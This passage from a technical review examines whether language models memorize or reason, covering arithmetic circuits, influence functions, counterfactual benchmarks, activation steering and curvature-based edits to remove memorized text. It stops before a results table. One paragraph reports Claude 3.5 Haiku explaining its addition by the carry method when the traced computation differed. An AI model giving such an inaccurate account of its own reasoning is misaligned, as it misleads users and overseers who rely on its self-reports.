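Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers to identify features, which are patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning. They found two paths running in parallel.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate an entry in what amounts to a memorized addition table, which gives 5 as the last digit of the sum. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

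The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers. The estimate only has to fall between 90 and 100 for the answer to be right. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation didn't match the computation they had traced.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. In one academic citation, the year of publication, 1995, was the sum of the journal's volume number, 36, and the year before its first volume, 1959. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. The model had memorized the small sum but could apply it in contexts quite unlike a list of sums.

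Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar separation among the digits of longer numbers. "Modular" in the title refers to separate modules, not to clock arithmetic. They identified groups of MLP neurons whose activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds, then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the activity of the units neurons from the second sum into the first made the model answer 573.

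This is strong evidence against stored answers. A model that retrieved whole sums might answer 578 or 773, but retrieval would not explain 573, which is the answer to neither problem. The table shows, for additions without carries, how often copying one group changed the model's answer to the expected mixture.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
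| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Many attempts failed, particularly in the largest model, so these groups don't account for the whole computation. In Llama 3 8B, the groups together also included an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

Carries seem to depend on parts of the model other than the units neurons. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the answer shifted mainly towards 572. If the carry had been copied along with the units digit, the answer would have shifted towards 582. In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate of size handles carrying, which would explain why the units neurons don't transmit the carry. However, the two studies examined different models, and neither tested this explanation.

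The division also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so it must produce all three digits at once. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, the researchers found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units.

### Symbols, code and word problems

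If a model had learned sums as pieces of text, it might need separate mechanisms for the same sum written as "3 + 4", as a line of Python and as a story about apples. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita compared these formats in three Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). They listed the most important MLP neurons for each format, then kept those on all three lists.

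The 8-billion-weight model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the activity of all late-layer MLP neurons except the shared ones with averages. Performance fell quickly when they replaced the activity of only the shared neurons, but changed little when they did this to an equal number of random neurons. The tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the model may still read problems differently depending on their format.

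Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from different circuits. But the successful attempt had already produced the right answer, and the copied activity may have carried it over. The experiment shows that the model represents answers similarly in each format, but not where the failed attempt went wrong, which could have been in reading the problem.

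Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, reached a compatible result with another method. In five models, calculations in numerals and in number words used similar sets of connections between components, while spelling out an expression without calculating it used different connections. The connections used seem to depend more on the task than on whether the numbers are written as numerals or words.

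### The effect of common numbers

An older finding appears to support the view that models look up stored answers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on the Pile, using tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. The models did better on problems whose terms were common in the training data. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the least common tenth.

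This is evidence against the models using a procedure that works equally well for every number, but it doesn't show that they had stored the sums. If 87 was rare in a model's training data, the model may represent it imprecisely, and any method that uses this representation will then make more mistakes. Common numbers also tend to be small, so when the models tested by Kantamneni and Tegmark did worse on larger numbers, the cause could have been either rarity or size. A better test for stored answers would compare common sums with rare sums made from equally common numbers.

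Newer models leave less room for such an effect in simple addition. Llama 3 8B and 70B made no mistakes on the 1,000 three-digit additions that Baeumel and colleagues used to find their neurons, although none of them involved carrying. Multiplication is less reliable. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% as word problems. The rarity of the numbers can't explain these differences, because each format used the same numbers.

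### Heuristics and procedures at different scales

Much of the disagreement over whether models use heuristics or procedures comes from describing the same computation at different scales. A neuron that responds to results ending in 4 looks like a heuristic on its own, but it could also be responding to one part of the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of important neurons in GPT-J rose and fell with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

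Baeumel and colleagues make a similar suggestion about digits. In a small exploratory analysis, they found a neuron in the units group for even results and one in the hundreds group for results from 900 to 999. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also describes one computation for the size of the answer and another for properties such as whether it is even. It attributes the second mainly to attention layers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP layers did most of the computation in GPT-J.

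Researchers still disagree about how general the method is. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but these studies mostly used numbers short enough to fit in one token. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones, with a sharp break at 100, so its method for two-digit sums may not extend to longer numbers. For the numbers tested so far, the evidence favours a computation that combines reusable parts, some of them memorized, over a table of complete answers.

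Arithmetic may therefore fall in the middle of the proposed spectrum because a single sum uses both memory and computation, rather than because a model looks up some sums and computes others. This also makes damage to the weights hard to interpret. Merullo and colleagues found that removing weight directions impaired arithmetic, but the model need not have stored the sums in those directions. Similar damage might instead shift the model's estimate for 36 + 59 from 92 to 89. With its addition table intact, the model would still find that the answer ends in 5, but it would choose 85 because that is the closest such number to 89.

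## What reasoning draws from the training data

To find out what a model learned a method from, researchers can look for the training documents that made its answer more likely. Tracing the computation inside the model shows how it reaches the answer, but not where the method came from. If a model solves equations by recalling worked examples, the most influential documents should contain the answers to those equations. If it has learned a method, the most influential documents should explain or apply that method, and the same ones should help with many equations.

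### Estimating the influence of a document

Retraining a model without a document, as in tests of counterfactual memorization, is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model alone, by approximating how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence}(x) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

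Here *θ* is the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and *L* is the loss on document *x*. The gradients ∇*f* and ∇*L* show how *f* and *L* change as each weight changes. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Multiplying −*H*⁻¹ by ∇*L* gives the shift in the weights that the document would cause, and multiplying that shift by ∇*f* gives its effect on the answer's log-probability.

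Suppose a document's gradient is equally large along two directions in weight space, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along one and 0.1 along the other. Counting the document slightly more in training would move the model 100 times as far along the flatter direction, because moving that way raises the loss on the rest of the training data less. The document would therefore have much more influence on answers that depend on the flatter direction.

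For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent, and applied it only to the MLP layers. They tested the method on the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model (to train it further for particular tasks). When they removed the documents the method ranked as most influential and repeated the fine-tuning, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

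### Documents that contain answers and documents that contain methods

Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, that were trained on the same data. Ranking all of that data by its influence on the answer to a single question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they estimated how much each document influenced the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

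The mathematical questions covered three tasks on which the models scored at least 80%. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores cover those steps as well as the final answer.

For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. For the slope questions, they also searched the top 100 for formulas or code that calculate a slope.

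| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% is only two questions, which would be 5% of 40, and in both cases the steps of the answer came from separate documents. The larger model's rate for facts is probably lower because it was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. The documents with a method for finding slopes included a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question about the formula.

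Documents also tended to have a similar influence on different questions from the same mathematical task. A document that made one slope calculation more likely usually did the same for the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. The researchers repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation did seem to come from how the steps were laid out.

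The lack of answers in the most influential documents is the weakest of these results as evidence for a general method. Ruis and colleagues searched part of their sample to check whether it contained the answers at all. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to a step but were not among the most influential. For the slope questions and equations, they found such documents for only three steps, so the answers to most of those questions may have been absent from the sample.

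Influence scores, like counterfactual scores, can miss knowledge that is repeated in many documents. Thousands of documents state or imply that 7 − 4 = 3, so the model already predicts the 3 almost perfectly. That part of each document contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the document gets a low score for the answer even if the model has memorized it. The similar influence across questions and the documents about slopes are better evidence that the models had learned a method.

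Individual documents influenced the mathematical answers less than the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer, which suggests that the models drew on a broader set of documents for mathematics. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, which suggests the opposite. Ruis and colleagues think this may be because a model needs to see a fact in many places before it remembers it, but they also say the result could be noise.

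Computer code was prominent in the rankings for mathematics. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected from their share of the training data, and other code appeared about twice as often as expected. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so training on more of it might not always help.

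The models might instead rely on a few rare documents that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, especially since the documents they found were so relevant. The study also treats the attention heads as fixed and ignores the effect of fine-tuning. It estimates influence on the probability of an answer, which is not quite the same as influence on whether the answer is right. It covers only three easy mathematical tasks, so it cannot show how models learn to write a proof or plan an experiment.

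### Whether answers follow the frequencies in the training data

A model that relies on memory should give higher probabilities to answers that its training data often pairs with the question. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, turned this idea into a measure called distributional memorization. They took short phrases from questions and answers, kept the pairs with related meanings, and counted how often each pair occurred in the same document. For a question phrase *a* and an answer phrase *b*,

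$$P_{\text{data}}(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ and } b \text{ occur in the same document}}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

If *a* occurs 1,000 times and *b* accompanies it 600 times, the ratio is 0.6. The researchers ranked the pairs by this ratio and again by the probability the model gave to *b*. Distributional memorization is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

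In Pythia models, the correlation for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was above 0.35 in the version of the measure that showed the strongest effect, and it increased with model size. For translation between European languages, the correlation was not statistically significant at any size. Larger models also produced more translations containing phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

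The larger models still translated better from languages with more matching phrase pairs in the training data, although their choice of words did not follow the frequencies of those pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transfer translation skills from one language to another. Ruis and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where a document can improve a model's method without supplying the answer.

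The correlation was also insignificant for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but this is weak evidence about successful reasoning because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. For MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the contrast between knowledge and reasoning depended on phrase length. The effect was stronger for knowledge questions with phrases of three words or word fragments, but about equal for knowledge and reasoning questions with phrases of five.

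Even for trivia, following frequencies is only part of what a model learns. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied a related measure to versions of Pythia saved during training. The measure correlates the model's predictions with those of a simple predictor that looks up the longest stretch of preceding text found in the training data, usually no more than five tokens. The correlation peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising, so the later improvements must have come from something other than closer imitation of short phrases.

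### Familiar problems with a change

A model can do well on a reasoning test because it trained on the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. The Hubble experiments showed that even a single copy of a question can help. Some tests also require less reasoning than they appear to. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that many items in MMLU and similar benchmarks ask for a definition or fact that a model can recall.

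Researchers often check for memorized answers by changing the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses small edits that change a problem's meaning, as well as paraphrases, to investigate why models sometimes solve school mathematics problems without writing any steps. A model that has memorized the answer may repeat it after the meaning changes, while one that has worked it out should answer both versions correctly. The paraphrase test is less informative because models can often recall a stored fact however the question is worded.

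In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of whole tasks instead of single questions. They asked four models, including GPT-4, to add in unusual number bases, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to write programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. In base 9, for example, 36 + 45 is 82, because the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, but an answer memorized in base 10 would be wrong.

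Across 11 tasks, the models did much worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers also checked whether a model understood the new rule, for example by asking for the next number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the task itself. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

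Familiarity explained part of the pattern, since the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. But models that did well under the normal rules also tended to do well under the changed ones, so some of their ability carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum. Their results would also fit a model that uses a general method for some problems and a memorized one for others. The drop in accuracy is not a direct measure of memorization, because unfamiliar rules can make a task harder even for someone who understands it.

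Those scores are for models from 2023. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions, such as the one on the Apollo programme. They made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing the names, dates and numbers while keeping the logic of the questions. The prompt includes the text, so a model that reasons only from the text should do equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

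Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, scored 95.67% on the real texts and 92.30% on the fictitious ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, its accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, and the other models lost between 6.5 and 8.1. Longer reasoning did not close the gap between real and fictitious texts for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that lets users choose how long it reasons.

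When the models got a reasoning question about a fictitious text wrong, their answer matched the real-world fact in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, so they were not simply reciting the real answers. Accuracy also fell on questions whose answers the text stated outright, and the drop was significant for six of the nine models. Part of the problem may therefore be difficulty keeping track of unfamiliar names and numbers, which would make any method less reliable.

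Models can also apply a familiar approach where it doesn't belong. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions worded like riddles but with straightforward answers. On average, the models used the inventive thinking suited to a riddle in 49.7% of these cases, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that there was no trick, but each of the others looked for one more than a third of the time. The questions were new, so the models had no stored answers for them and instead carried over a way of approaching riddles from training.

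These gaps are much smaller than the collapse in base-9 arithmetic, but the tests are too different to measure progress since 2023, because replacing the names in a text is a milder change than replacing the rules of addition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dates from February 2026, so its scores do not describe the newest models.

### Puzzles that models memorize and learn to solve

Memorizing examples does not prevent a model from learning the method behind them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied both with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Zoe says "Liam is a knave" and Liam says "We are both knights". If Zoe were a knave, Liam would have to be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Zoe is the knight and Liam is the knave. If Liam instead says "At least one of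 us is a knave", Zoe is the knave and Liam is the knight. A model that relied only on its memory of the first puzzle would get the second one wrong.

The researchers generated thousands of such puzzles and fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on some of them. They then altered the puzzles and calculated a memorization score:

$$\text{memorization score} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

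If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the puzzles are changed, its score is 0.5. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on the training puzzles with eight people.

Memorization and unreliable reasoning can both raise the score. A model that had memorized nothing but had an independent 70% chance of solving any puzzle would score 0.21, because out of 100 puzzles it would, on average, solve 70 and then fail the altered versions of 21 of those. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones helps separate the two causes. The fine-tuned models generally had higher scores on the puzzles they had trained on, as they should if they had memorized some of them.

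The fine-tuned models also became better at solving new puzzles. GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 of them, with the answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones. Random guessing would get all eight roles right once in 256 attempts. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the new ones before. Training on puzzles with one number of people also generally improved performance on puzzles with a different number.

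As training continued, Llama solved more of its training puzzles and its memorization score rose, but it failed a smaller share of the solved puzzles after they were changed. Memorization and consistency increased together, unlike in the small network that learned modular addition, where a general method eventually replaced the memorized answers.

Llama improved on new puzzles even when every answer it trained on was wrong. The researchers made the answers wrong by switching the roles of one or more people, so many still had some roles right, and the model could apparently learn from those. GPT-4o mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

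The best standard model in 2024 solved 11% of the eight-person puzzles without fine-tuning, but o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, already solved 86%. The standard models' results therefore don't show how well current models can do.

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes. The model could not have memorized the solution to a problem that no one had solved, but this leaves open how much of its proof combined techniques it had learned from other proofs.

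### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

If models use different mechanisms for reasoning and recall, the difference might be visible in their internal activity. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in models with 7 to 9 billion weights from four families. They had GPT-4o score questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning, and split the questions into two groups at 0.5. They added mathematics problems to the reasoning group and questions about facts and the humanities to the recall group.

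For each question, they recorded the model's internal state *h* at the last token before the answer. They then subtracted the average state for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha r$$

The difference *r* is a direction in the model's activity. The second formula adds *α* times *r* to the model's state during a new question. This makes the state more like that of a typical reasoning question if *α* is positive, and more like that of a recall question if *α* is negative.

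This direction clearly separated the two groups of questions, including those in different languages and subjects. Programming tasks, which need both knowledge and reasoning, lay near the boundary. A question's position also correlated with the score GPT-4o gave it, at 0.840 in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B.

Hong and colleagues interpret these correlations as evidence of a gradual scale, but two separate groups of questions of equal size, with no order inside either group, would already give a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. Mistral's result is therefore weak evidence that anything lies between the two groups, and Llama's is somewhat better evidence. Some correlation was also to be expected because GPT-4o's scores had helped to define the direction.

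The researchers then steered the models with positive values of *α* for reasoning questions and negative values for recall questions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after steering. PopQA is a set of questions about facts.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
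| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The researchers also tested steering on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Steering the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a small amount of it slightly improved accuracy on the originals. This would make sense if the models had memorized some of the GSM8K answers.

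The steering results show that activity along this direction affects the answers, but not that it switches between two mechanisms. It could instead affect which approach a model takes. In one example, Llama 3 8B had to say how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. It treated the question as a calculation and divided the speed by four. After the researchers steered it towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed does not depend on frequency. The model evidently already had the relevant knowledge, and steering changed whether it used it.

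The direction may also partly reflect the topic of a question. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, repeated the separation test in Qwen3-0.6B with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier given only the words in each question reached 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use such different vocabulary that a direction could separate them without reflecting how the model will answer. Wording is a less complete explanation for Hong and colleagues' result, which held across languages and subjects, though reasoning questions in any language are likely to contain more numbers.

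Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further on GSM8K using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The two groups of questions were still almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, where 1 would mean no change and 0 would mean perpendicular. This result comes from one small model and one further round of training. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar patterns before and after instruction training in three of their four model families.

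A direction in a model's activity is also different from a direction in its weights. The same weights could help produce both reasoning and recall, with the activity along *r* affecting how the model uses them. Even if that activity perfectly separated reasoning questions from recall questions, this would not show that developers could delete the weights behind one ability without damaging the other.

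## Loss curvature and the weights that memorized text relies on

To find out whether memorized text depends on particular weight directions, researchers can examine the weights themselves instead of the model's activity. Merullo and colleagues sorted weight directions by loss curvature and removed the flattest ones, along which moving the weights raises the model's error least. Late in training, the loss has almost stopped falling, so a small step of size *ε* along a direction *d* changes it by roughly

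$$L(\theta + \varepsilon d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, \varepsilon^2$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights and *h* is the curvature along *d*. A step of 0.1 along *d* adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies of memorization mostly measured curvature for one training example at a time. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) trained image classifiers until they fitted every label. At regular intervals during training, they measured how sharply the loss on each picture curved when its pixels changed slightly, then averaged the measurements into a score for each picture. The pictures with the highest curvature were rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. When they deliberately mislabelled 1% of CIFAR10, a mislabelled picture had higher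 curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. The scores also resembled counterfactual memorization scores, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 on one dataset and 0.72 on another. Computing them required training one network instead of thousands.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* that, under certain assumptions, a picture's counterfactual score cannot exceed a multiple of its curvature plus a constant. The constant includes error terms multiplied by the number of training examples, so for a dataset of 50,000 pictures the limit is informative only if those errors are tiny. In their experiments, though, the score and curvature rose together roughly linearly.

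The link between loss curvature and memorization is weaker in image generators. Sule, Yu and colleagues found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) that average curvature rose as a model began to copy its training images. But once the model was copying all of them, the curvature for an individual image did not predict how often the model reproduced it. For language models, *REMIND* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss around slightly altered versions of a passage to tell whether a model has retained the passage, forgotten it or never seen it. This method scored 82% on a classification measure where guessing scores 50%.

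These studies all changed the input, whereas Merullo and colleagues studied changes to the weights. If a network's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix, any small change to one input has the same effect on that example as some small change to the matrix. An example that is fragile to one kind of change is therefore fragile to the other. But changing the matrix also affects every other example, so the loss curvature for one example doesn't show how much a direction in weight space matters to the model as a whole.

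Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, which reverses the earlier finding. For a direction *d* and *N* training examples, the average is

$$\bar h(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(d)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples. One direction supports a skill needed for all of them, such as matching a verb to its subject, and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction supports recall of a single passage and has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999, so its average curvature is 0.1. A step of 0.1 along the second direction adds 0.5 to the loss on the memorized passage but only 0.0005 to the average loss, while the same step along the first direction adds 0.005 to both. The direction that most affects the loss on the memorized passage is therefore one of the flattest on average.

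Merullo and colleagues write that sharp private directions largely cancel out in the average. "Are diluted" would be more accurate than "cancel out", because the estimate averages squared quantities, which cannot be negative. Low average curvature can mean either that few texts use a direction or that many texts use it slightly. For example, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 on all 1,000 examples has the same average as the private one, although it contributes slightly to everything the model does.

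### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million entries, and a full table of its curvature would have 1.6 quadrillion. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which is closely related to the method that Ruis and colleagues used to trace influential documents. K-FAC replaces the full table with two smaller matrices, which have a total of 116 million entries in this example.

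The matrix *W* turns an input list *a* into an output list *Wa*. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The simplest weight directions have the form *uv*ᵀ. Moving *W* along such a direction adds a multiple of *u* to the output whenever the input resembles *v*. The slope of the loss along this direction is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varepsilon} = (u^{\top} g)(v^{\top} a)$$

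K-FAC estimates curvature from the average square of this slope, a quantity called the Fisher information. A choice between two tokens shows why this works. If the model gives one token a probability of *p*, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is *p* − 1 if that token is the right answer and *p* if the other one is. Drawing the answer at random from the model's own probabilities gives an average squared slope of

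$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which equals the curvature. Because K-FAC draws the answers from the model, it doesn't need labelled data. The remaining step is to assume that the sizes of the inputs and the gradients are independent, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}g)^2 (v^{\top}a)^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}g)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v^{\top}a)^2\big] = (u^{\top} G u)(v^{\top} A v)$$

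The approximation is *F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, where *G* is the average of *gg*ᵀ, *A* is the average of *aa*ᵀ, and the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Merullo and colleagues computed both averages from about 20 million tokens of the model's training mix.

The independence assumption fails badly for a private direction, because its inputs and its gradients are large on the same example. Suppose that, among the 1,000 examples, (*u*ᵀ*g*)² and (*v*ᵀ*a*)² are both 10 on the memorized passage and 0 on the other 999. Their product is 100 on that passage, so the true average is 0.1, as before. K-FAC averages each factor separately, gets 0.01 for both, and multiplies them to get 0.0001. For the shared direction, where both factors are 1 on every example, K-FAC gives the correct value of 1. K-FAC therefore exaggerates the difference between private and shared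 directions. This makes its estimate of curvature worse, but it may help an edit meant to remove memorized text.

Memorized passages may contribute little to the average curvature both because they are rare and because the model is confident about them. In the formula for two tokens, the curvature is 0.25 when the model gives the next token a probability of 50%, but only 0.0099 at 99%. A model that recites a passage with near certainty will therefore have little curvature there, unless its scores are unusually sensitive to the weights.

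### How the edit selects weights

The K-FAC edit rewrites *W* in terms of the eigenvectors of *G* and *A*. These are perpendicular directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ that measure the average squared gradient or input along each one. Every pair of directions has a coefficient, which is the amount of that pair in the matrix, and a curvature mass:

$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

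The edit ranks the pairs by curvature mass and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a chosen fraction *ρ* of the total. It sets the coefficients of the other pairs to zero and converts the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

In an example with invented coefficients, a 2 × 2 matrix has *λ* = (3, 1) and *μ* = (4, 1). Its curvature masses add up to 20, so with *ρ* = 0.6 the edit keeps only the pair with a mass of 12.

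| Pair | Curvature mass | Coefficient | Estimated rise in loss if removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁, *v*₁ | 12 | 1 | 6 | yes |
| *u*₁, *v*₂ | 3 | 5 | 37.5 | no |
| *u*₂, *v*₁ | 4 | 2 | 8 | no |
| *u*₂, *v*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

The edit keeps 60% of the curvature mass but only one of the four coefficients, and it discards the largest. The fourth column applies the formula for a small step, ½*hε*², using the coefficient as the step size. By that estimate, removing the second pair does six times as much damage as removing the first. The formula is unreliable for steps this large, but the example shows that the edit selects weights by how much a small change of fixed size affects the loss on typical text, rather than by how much harm their removal should do.

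*CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC for nearly the opposite purpose. It changes what a language model knows, confining the changes to low-curvature directions so that they do less damage to the model's other abilities. If low-curvature directions can hold new information that the model then uses, a K-FAC edit applied afterwards ought to remove much of it. Checking this would help test whether both methods work with the same kind of direction.

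### The effect on recitation

Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorized text uses low-curvature directions more than other text does. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. At the input to the MLP layer in block 22, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature were 23.1% more active on memorized passages than on other text, while the 10% with the highest curvature were 26% more active on other text. The difference was consistent, but both kinds of text used both groups of directions, so the two kinds of text don't rely on separate sets of weights.

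They then edited two of the three weight matrices in each of the MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. The main test used passages from the training data for which the model, given a 64-token prompt, could reproduce the next 48 tokens word for word. In a second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations, which they had not used to design the edit.

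They compared the K-FAC edit with two other methods. Balanced Subnet is a supervised method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off. It raises the loss on a list of passages to forget while keeping the loss low on a list of ordinary text. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a weight matrix into components and removes the smallest ones, without using the data or the curvature. The table gives the share of passages that each model still recited exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

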